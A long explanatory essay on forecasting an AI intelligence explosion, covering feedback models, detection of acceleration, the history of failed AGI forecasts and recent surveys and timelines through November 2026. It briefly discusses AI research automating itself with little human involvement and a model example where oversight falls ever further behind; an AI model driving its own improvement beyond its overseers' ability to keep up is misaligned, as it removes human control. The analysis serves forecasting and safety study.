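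The average wait is infinite because each time the wait doubles, the chance of waiting that long only halves. Waits of 10 to 20 years, 20 to 40 years and 40 to 80 years therefore each add roughly six months to the average, and there are infinitely many such bands. The very long waits come from values of r barely above 1, so the average is infinite for any smooth distribution of r that gives meaningful probability to values around 1.

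The infinity itself isn't important, because no real process would follow the same equation for thousands of years. But an "expected date" would still be a poor summary, because it would depend mostly on the slowest cases. Probabilities summarise the forecast better. The same assumptions give a 63 per cent chance of a runaway within five years of full automation, an 11 per cent chance of a later one and a 26 per cent chance of none.

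### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Even if nobody can date a runaway in advance, an observer might still notice one early. Li and colleagues studied a deliberately easy version of this task. An observer sees every improvement as it arrives and must decide whether the average rate of improvements is constant, which means steady exponential growth, or has risen by a known percentage with each improvement since the start. The observer also knows the starting rate, makes only one decision, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction.

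Suppose again that each improvement is a doubling. Under steady growth, the waits average 4.5 months each. Under acceleration they average 4.5 months, then 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and so on. Individual waits vary so much that a single wait of three months fits either explanation, and the observer needs nine doublings to decide. The table shows what happens if progress really is accelerating. (The last column follows from the equation.)

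| Effect of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to a decision (months) | Average time left (months) | Speed of progress compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent better | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 1.7 times |
| 10 per cent better | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 3 times |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11 times |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 89 times |

Small improvements give an earlier warning because the observer has more of them to count. If improvements that are already small become eight times smaller, the observer needs about four times as many, but they arrive in about half the time. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer decides only after progress has become more than ten times as fast, with less than two months left on average.

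### What real observers would lack

A real observer would also have to estimate the starting rate. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that this would require about 1.6 times as many improvements. The observer would not know how strong the acceleration was either, and if it could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would be enough. The acceleration might also begin partway through the record. An observer who repeated the test after every improvement would raise false alarms more often than the 5 per cent allowed.

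Even counting improvements is difficult. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced, and the next day it withdrew three because of a sign error. Li and colleagues use this case to show that a result can be released before it has been verified, and that even a verified result may not speed up AI research. Chan and colleagues add that AI companies use their newest systems internally first, so much of AI research could become automated before outsiders saw any evidence of it.

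Other kinds of data might give an earlier warning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines scores from many tests into one measure of capability. In a simulation where AI suddenly began to improve twice as fast, the method detected the change about three months after it began. A gradual change would be harder to detect, and in the smooth version of the feedback equation the pace takes about eight months to double. Real test scores may also be messier than the simulated data.

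Detecting acceleration would still not prove that AI was causing it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which more computing power, money or human effort makes AI improve faster without necessarily changing whether the feedback from AI to its own improvement can sustain itself. Fast growth therefore doesn't prove that the loop is self-sustaining, and slow growth doesn't rule it out. An observer would have to separate AI's contribution from that of rising investment.

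Ord also argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude a mathematical singularity, because the answer depends on how the process behaves beyond that period. Suppose that some measure of intelligence grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure remains finite at every date, even though its growth looks explosive. This limitation matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the next two years will be dangerously fast.

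### Delays and limits that remove the date

If better software enlarges the AI workforce only after a fixed delay, the model no longer has a singularity, but growth can still become extremely fast. With a three-month delay and the central estimates, the number of completed doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months in the delayed version of the equation that Li and colleagues solved.

With the same constants, the version without a delay reaches infinity after 16.65 months, when software in the delayed version is only about ten times as good as at the start. Steady doubling every 4.5 months would have made it 13 times as good by then. The delayed version falls behind steady doubling at first because the workforce stays at its original size for three months while the remaining problems get harder.

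Physical limits would eventually have a similar effect, because the curve never reaches infinity if the rate of new improvements levels off, however high that rate is. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power and data.

Companies could also assign some of their AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Assigning a constant share would only postpone the date. If half of the workforce did other work from the start, the 16.65 months would become about 44. To turn the runaway into ordinary exponential growth, the share would have to rise with capability, reaching 47 per cent when software was ten times as good as at the start and 85 per cent when it was a thousand times as good. Removing the singularity this way would not necessarily make AI safe. In one example from Li and colleagues, capability grows only exponentially and nearly all AI labour eventually goes into oversight,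 yet oversight keeps falling further behind.

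## The record of dated predictions and the objection that strong AI is late

The timelines in the feedback models start on the day AI takes over AI research, so anyone who wants a calendar date has to guess when that day will come. Researchers have been predicting since the 1950s when strong AI will arrive, and many of their dates have passed without it. Critics often treat this record as evidence against the singularity itself.

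### What the early forecasters said

For the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts. The project wanted to know how much past errors should change its own expectations. The table lists the best-known claims, including those of Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research.

| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by late 2026 |
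|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Within twenty years, machines will be technically able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Wrong |
| Good, 1962 | Machines will take over the hardest problems of science in about 1978 | 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | 2000 | No such machine |
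| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | About 1997 | Wrong on most readings |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | 2004 | No such machine |
| Vinge, 1993 | "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | 2023 | Disputable |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | 2030 | Still open |

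Simon's sentence about "any work" is often dated 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs like operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. But people can have a comparative advantage in driving excavators even if machines can drive them too, provided the machines are worth more elsewhere. Simon still expected machines to be technically able to do all human work by 1980, so his forecast was wrong even in context.

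Good predicted a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1959. His earlier estimate was 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", for a really useful artificial brain, which puts the central date at 1979. In 1970 his central date for an ultraintelligent machine was 1994, 24 years away.

The most quoted forecast may be an invention. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied it at once and later called the quotation "made up". The article contains other plain errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing. Minsky was optimistic in the 1960s, but in 1961 he wrote only that machines "may surpass us" within our lifetime, a claim that no outcome could prove wrong. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that many other forecasts made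 ten or more years ahead are also too imprecise to judge.

The famous quotations also misrepresent what the field as a whole believed. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. A later search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992. The common joke that experts have been promising strong AI in twenty years ever since the 1950s is therefore wrong about that period.

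Vinge mentioned a friend's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, and he gave the 2005–2030 window so that nobody could accuse him of moving the deadline. In a 2003 note, printed in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, he still thought the window reasonable. It has four years left. His other deadline, thirty years from March 1993, has passed without superhuman intelligence, but he predicted only that the "technological means" to create it would exist by then. He will have been right if someone builds such a system in 2028 with methods and chips that existed in 2023.

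Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Hardware would become very powerful, but nobody could organise it into anything intelligent because large software projects would fail. He joked that the effectiveness of software might grow only as the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. He suggested judging which outcome was more likely by watching progress in large software projects and in applying biological ideas to massively parallel machines. Neural networks trained on thousands of chips closely match the second of these, and they have worked far better than most people expected in 2003. Their success is evidence for his view, but it doesn't show whether four more years will be enough.

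### The 95 forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tried to replace anecdotes with statistics. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster assigned a 50 per cent chance. He counted a group of expert opinions as one forecast, using the median expert's date.

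The predicted dates varied widely, and forecasts often differed by fifty years. About a third of the dates fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecast (21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert). They interpreted this as a habit of placing AI too far away for the forecast to be checked during the forecaster's career, but close enough to make the work seem important. They also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which counts against the theory.

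The clustering is real, but it may reflect when and from whom the forecasts were collected. Muehlhauser looked at 65 individual forecasts from this collection and found that 23 came from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and another 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s. If many people in 2011 expect AI in about 2031, their forecasts will cluster twenty years ahead even if none of them ever changes the date. Good's own forecasts do recede, but showing that the date recedes in general would require following the same people, or the same kind of people, over several decades.

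Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet. The public data had a column for how each forecaster reached the date, with "expert authority" among the possible answers, but no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read "expert authority" as "this person is an expert", which put Kurzweil, Good and several others in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

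Armstrong also sorted the forecasts by who had made them. The "AGI" group is people working specifically on general AI, and the "AI" group is other AI researchers.

| Group | Forecasts of 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts of more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 54 per cent | 8 per cent |
| AI | 27 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Futurists | 47 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Others | 13 per cent | 50 per cent |
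| All | 36 per cent | 22 per cent |

People who worked on general AI expected it soonest, which is unsurprising, since someone who thought it was a century away would probably have chosen other work. Mainstream AI researchers made forecasts of 10 to 25 years half as often. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The table can't show which group was more accurate, because most of the deadlines had not yet passed.

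Armstrong and Sotala's original comparison of failed forecasts with the rest is also weaker than it looks. They found that 15 forecasts that had already failed resembled the others, with the same bulge around twenty years, and they suspected that newer forecasts shared the same errors. But only forecasts with short enough horizons could have failed by 2012, so a 1970 prediction of AI in 2050 could not be among the failures.

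Their general reason for distrusting these forecasts still holds after the correction. Experts do well at tasks they repeat many times with quick feedback, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather. Strong AI has never arrived, so forecasters have no earlier arrival to learn from. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, came to a similar view from five case studies, including Kurzweil's predictions and the plans for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that founded the field. They found that experts were generally overconfident.

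### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, uses the delay to argue against the runaway itself. He is a management scholar at the University of Tunis, and his paper, dated 30 November 2025, responds to two publications from that year that predicted superintelligence would destroy or displace humanity. In the sixty years since Good's article, he finds "exactly zero instances" of what Good described.

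He argues that if AI had begun to drive its own improvement, there should be traces of it by now. Systems set to improve themselves should keep improving, but in his reading every such experiment gained a little over one or two rounds and then levelled off. Some of the big new ideas in AI should come from AI, but people came up with all of the big ideas from 2023 to 2025. Each advance should need less human effort and money than the last. Instead, by his figures, annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Performance has also followed smooth curves, with no sudden bend, as computing power grew more than a millionfold. He concludes that a reasonable person should by now have become more sceptical of a near-term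 catastrophe.

The point about self-improvement experiments is a good one, and it agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that virtually all current systems improve only within a fixed framework. The statistical evidence is weaker. No system can score above 100 per cent on MMLU, so yearly gains must shrink as scores approach that limit, whatever is happening to the systems' abilities. The smooth curves plot performance against computing power, not time, so they would look the same even if AI were designing the chips and running the laboratory, as long as more computing power kept producing the same improvement. Even on a chart against time, a hyperbola has no bend that marks the start of a runaway.

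The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are weaker evidence against Good's argument than they seem. His argument begins with a machine that designs machines better than people can, and until such a machine exists, both Good and his critics would expect no explosion. Before December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago built a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite, none of which could sustain a chain reaction. The team learned almost nothing from the lack of a runaway reaction, but measuring the multiplication factor k in each pile showed them how much better the materials had to be and how large a pile they needed. The equivalent for AI would be to measure how much AI now contributes to its own improvement. El Louadi's evidence about plateaus is useful because it comes closer to such a measurement than his count of years does.

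By Muehlhauser's account, most of the field had given up on general intelligence as a medium-term goal by the mid-1970s, so researchers did not make the "sixty years of concerted effort" that El Louadi describes.

Progress has also been less smooth in the year since El Louadi's paper. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among its topics a claim by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI progress had doubled. This doesn't refute El Louadi, because faster progress could come from more money and chips as well as from AI's own work, but it does mean that a chart ending in 2025 is no longer reliable.

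### What seventy years of waiting prove

The rule of succession, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is a standard way to turn a run of failures into a probability. If all we know about an event is that it has failed to happen in n trials, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial. If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts as a trial, strong AI has failed to arrive 70 times, and its chance of arriving in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4 per cent.

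For the next twenty years, one multiplies the chances of failing each time:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91 = 71/91

The chance of failure is then 78 per cent, so even someone who considers only the long wait should give strong AI a 22 per cent chance of arriving within two decades. Seventy years of failure are a good reason not to expect it next year, but not to rule it out by 2046.

However, the rule has serious faults. Applied in 1956, with no failures yet on record, it would have given strong AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year and a 95 per cent chance within twenty, which is almost as confident as Simon was. The rule also gives 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2025. If each trial is instead an amount of research effort equal to all the work done in 1956, and effort grew by, for example, 5 per cent a year, the 70 years contain about 588 trials.

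| Assumption | Chance of strong AI in the next 20 years |
|---|---|
| Every year counts the same | 22 per cent |
| Effort grew by 5 per cent a year and now stays level | 50 per cent |
| Effort grew by 5 per cent a year and continues to do so | 63 per cent |

The record of failure is identical in all three rows.

Above all, the rule ignores visible progress. If a bridge has been under construction for three years and has not yet opened, the rule gives it a 20 per cent chance of opening next year. An engineer who looked at how much was left to build would give a much better estimate, which might be 0 or 99 per cent.

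The lateness of strong AI can raise the chance that it will arrive soon. Someone in 1956 might have given a 50 per cent chance that strong AI would never come and spread the other 50 per cent evenly over the next hundred years, which puts 10 per cent on each period of twenty years. After 70 years without strong AI, the chance that it will ever come has fallen to 23 per cent, but the chance for the next twenty years has risen to 15 per cent, because the rest of the original 50 per cent lies between now and 2056. With a different starting opinion, such as one that allowed for arrival in any century, the chance for the next twenty years would have fallen, so the wait alone doesn't show whether to raise or lower it.

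We can still learn something about methods from the early failures. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that the techniques of the day, which relied on rules and symbols that programmers wrote by hand, would not lead to general intelligence. The histories of AI that Muehlhauser read disagreed about the report. He doubted that a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger would have much to offer on AI, but after reading the report he judged its criticisms largely correct and "quite impressive in hindsight". Today's systems learn from data instead, so the failure of hand-written rules gives little reason to expect them to fail too. It gives more reason to distrust researchers' enthusiasm for whatever method they are using, because most of Dreyfus's contemporaries in AI barely answered him.

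### Whether strong AI has arrived

Counting 70 years without success requires a definition of success, and Alan Turing offered one in 1950. He expected that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average questioner 30 per cent of the time in a five-minute typed conversation. No machine did so reliably by then. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a machine and a person at the same time and then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a human character, participants chose it 73 per cent of the time, so a machine passed Turing's threshold about 25 years later than he expected.

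Few people took this as the arrival of strong AI, because five minutes of small talk turned out to require much less than Turing had supposed. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 refers to a harder version. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that it would come true. Under their terms, three judges each spend two hours with each of four candidates, three people and one machine. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as human as two of the three people. In two hours, a judge has time to teach the machine something new and see whether it has understood. The 2025 result therefore doesn't decide the bet, which is still open.

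People also disagree about whether the models released in September 2026 are already general. Some of that disagreement is about what the models can do, but much of it is about what "general" means. Simon's "any work that a man can do" included manual labour. The machine in the disputed *Life* quotation could read Shakespeare, tell a joke, grease a car and play office politics. Current AI could do the first two but not the third, because it has no hands. AI forecasters now often choose narrower milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

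Loose definitions also make it hard to judge forecasts that are about to fall due. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at around 6 per cent, but first had to define the prediction more exactly so that it could turn out true or false.

A runaway requires AI that can do AI research. A system with that ability could start one even if it couldn't grease a car, so the most demanding definitions of strong AI aren't relevant to the singularity. A machine that can pass for human in any conversation might contribute nothing to a runaway. The relevant date is when AI can do most of the work of improving AI, and of the famous forecasts before 1993, only Good's was about that.

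### Forecasts that people can already check

Short-term forecasts give better evidence about forecasters, because many of their dates have passed. Some milestones came earlier than forecast and others later. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares AI researchers' forecasts for various milestones with what happened. AI could write simple sorting programs in Python in 2021 and give good answers to open-ended factual questions in 2022, though both had been forecast for 2026. But when the article appeared, AI still couldn't beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which had been forecast for 2020, or fold laundry as well as a person, which had been forecast for mid-2021.

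Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has published an analysis of an AI forecasting tournament held on the prediction website Metaculus with money at stake. The forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. They overestimated how fast computing power and the number of research papers would grow and, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic measures. Because the errors ran in different directions, the results give a reason not to judge AI by a single kind of evidence.

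*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is the most detailed forecast that anyone can now check. It tells a story in which AI takes over coding at a leading company and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Many readers thought the group expected superintelligence that year. In a note added in November 2025, the group explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but that their medians were somewhat later. They had spread much of the probability over the many years after 2027, so an uneventful 2027 would not prove them wrong.

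The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions early in 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category to stop it from dominating. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent.

Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, against a predicted $18 billion, and one of the graders later wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion by October 2025, against a predicted date of June. The weakest result was for the amount by which AI speeds up AI software research, the quantity that matters most to a runaway. The graders had lowered their estimate of this speed-up at the start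 of the story, so by the end of 2025 it was only about as large as they had originally thought it was at the start.

Grading is less objective than such percentages suggest. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 AI would solve 85 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, up from 72 per cent. The graders found that the best model had reached only 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain, and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* called the same prediction remarkably close, because it credited that model with 80 per cent in August and a newer one with 82 per cent in September. The higher scores probably come from letting a model make several attempts and submit the best one. Grading also depends on the comparison chosen. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at the pace expected by the model used to make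 the forecast, but about a third more slowly than in the graph that the group first published, which contained an error.

The graders calculated that if everything continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

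The group's expected dates moved later during 2025, and at the time of the grading Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029. By April 2026, after several months in which coding systems improved faster than the group expected, he had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group updated again in November 2026 after a new METR report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with the result and puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent, which implies that the group now puts it at 50 per cent or more. In about nineteen months, the group's forecasters had moved their dates later by years and then reversed most of that change.

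## What researchers and forecasters now expect

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks in which year the chance of this will reach 50 per cent. In the newest survey, the answer was 2042.

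The survey behind that figure dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

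The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, so in this series strong AI has not stayed a fixed number of years away. Some of the drop between 2022 and 2023 could reflect a change in who answered, because AI Impacts went from about 700 participants from two publication venues to 2,778 from six. The latest drop, of five years, is harder to explain that way, since the last two surveys both drew on six venues.

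*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, whose combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The participants also gave at least even odds that by 2028 an AI would be able to download a large language model and fine-tune it without help, which is a small part of AI research.

### Tasks and occupations

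AI Impacts instead asked some of its participants when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully. The table shows the years in which the combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent probability.

| Survey | Machines can do every task | Every occupation can be automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

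An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, so the two dates should be close. As *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, the two questions went to different participants, so no one had to notice the conflict. But both groups came from the same pool of researchers, and it would be strange if their real opinions differed by half a century or more.

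Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording probably contribute. One possibility is that "task" makes people think of work computers already do, while "occupation" makes them think of nurses and plumbers. A change of wording moves the date by 56 years, while eight years of progress in AI moved it by 19, so 2042 deserves little weight as a specific year. The recent trend is better evidence, because both dates moved earlier in the 2023 survey and again in the 2024 survey, with nearly the same wording.

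Neither question asks when AI could take over AI research, which matters more for a runaway and could happen much earlier.

Who answers the surveys may also skew the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field. Portfolio mentions that researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less in the places AI Impacts recruits from, so its survey probably has too few of them, which may bias the results the other way. The low response rate could add to the bias, although AI Impacts found in 2023 that most of the groups it compared had replied at similar rates.

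### A later date for an easier target

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting geopolitical events). It surveyed them between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in June. The median date for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median estimate of the chance that it would, and that most of the panel would agree it had, was 80 per cent. Their answers therefore imply, very roughly, a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent). Without the assumption, their even-odds date would be later than 2050.

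*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone can grade AGI forecasts, gives the panel's definition. The AI must outperform experts in the top 10 per cent of their fields at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. This should be easier to reach than AI Impacts' standard, which includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the panel, answering more than a year after the AI Impacts respondents, gave a later date. The difference must come mostly from who was asked and how they were asked.

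*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in an earlier round, the panel's median expert predicted that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". A technology can be that important without improving itself, as electricity was. Portfolio notes that the panel's median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

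Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026*, published on 8 October, with the prediction "AGI 2027". He graded his ten predictions from the previous year, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee asks how he will grade this one when he hasn't said what would count as AGI. Without a definition, readers can't tell how much of the 23-year gap between Benaich's 2027 and the panel's 2050 comes from disagreement about the future and how much from different meanings of AGI.

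### What surveys say about speed

Knowing when human-level AI will arrive wouldn't tell us whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and few surveys ask about that. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) is an early exception, reporting answers collected in 2012 and 2013. The experts surveyed expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. That range is too broad to help much here, because it covers both an explosion lasting a few months and steady progress over a generation.

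In a small October 2026 poll about recursive self-improvement, the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Under the poll's definition, the process must be able to continue with little human involvement.

| When will it exist? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
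| It exists already | 26.2 per cent |
| Within two years | 21.4 per cent |
| In 3 to 25 years | 35 per cent |
| Never | 2.9 per cent |

Only 5.9 per cent of the respondents thought that superintelligence already existed, so most of those who said that recursive self-improvement had arrived can't have meant a process that had already made AI far more capable than humans. They may have meant that AI now writes code for its successors, which is true but could continue for years without leading to runaway improvement. The survey had 103 respondents, so even if Cybernews had drawn them at random from all AI researchers, the 26.2 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

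### Twenty-five interviews about a runaway

Interviews can avoid some of this vagueness, because the interviewer can define the terms and ask for reasons. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

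Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though they didn't necessarily expect an intelligence explosion. Many were worried because faster research would make every other danger arrive sooner, and 17 feared that regulators and institutions would fall behind. Researchers expressed technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews, most often citing limits on computing power (11 interviews), followed by data (five). But only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

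Participants agreed more about how automation would begin. Seventeen described AI becoming very good at programming, then taking on parts of research, and finally running whole research projects. They disagreed about the last step. Fifteen distinguished running experiments from deciding which ones are worth running, and they often expected the second to be harder for AI. Two of them thought that producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be difficult. A PhD student argued that nobody can recognise a paradigm-shifting idea in advance, so it is hard to train a system to produce them. But the student still expected AI to find substantially more efficient ways of training language models within a year or two. If that is right, runaway improvement in AI might go a long way before it required a paradigm-shifting idea.

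Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would require new concepts. Company researchers said that their colleagues regularly discussed automated AI research and that their leaders encouraged this. One academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

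Each group had an explanation for the other's views. A former company researcher said that people inside had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. More sceptical participants replied that the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Some company researchers also mentioned that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. That would fill the companies with believers even if working there taught them nothing new. The interviews can't separate the effect of inside knowledge from the effect of who chooses to work there.

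The split may also be partly regional. A professor in China said that people there considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies mostly wanted to make money from applications. Field and colleagues treat this regional difference as speculative because they had little international data.

The proportions shouldn't be generalized to all AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found some by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and others at workshops on self-improving models, and recruited ten through referrals and professional contacts. People who considered the subject silly were unlikely to be in this sample. Field alone developed the categories for sorting the answers, and an AI system, Claude, then judged participants' positions on several of the main questions. Some of the counts are also hard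 to reconcile. In the summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal or government use, but in the main text, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected internal use.

The study's definitions of an intelligence explosion varied slightly. One was "exponential growth in AI capabilities", while another was explosive growth beyond human comprehension. A researcher could expect the first without the second, since AI capabilities have arguably been growing exponentially for years under human direction.

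### The forecasts of November 2026

The people who forecast the runaway itself have changed their expectations the most. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts as of 10 November. Its main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. Now all of the forecasters think it will probably happen in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

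The main reason was a report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's own model had implied a less than 4 per cent chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending staff-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. Among the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. These dates are fairly close, but several of the methods depend on the same few months of data from one company. The February date also comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model three months earlier, and the group hasn't reached a firm conclusion about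 why the model was wrong.

Judgement plays a large part in these dates even when a model produces them. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved to an earlier date, partly because of new measurements and partly because he had lowered his estimate of how capable an AI must be to replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that he had previously thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80 per cent success rate. He reduced this to one year after seeing how capable Claude Opus 4.6 was.

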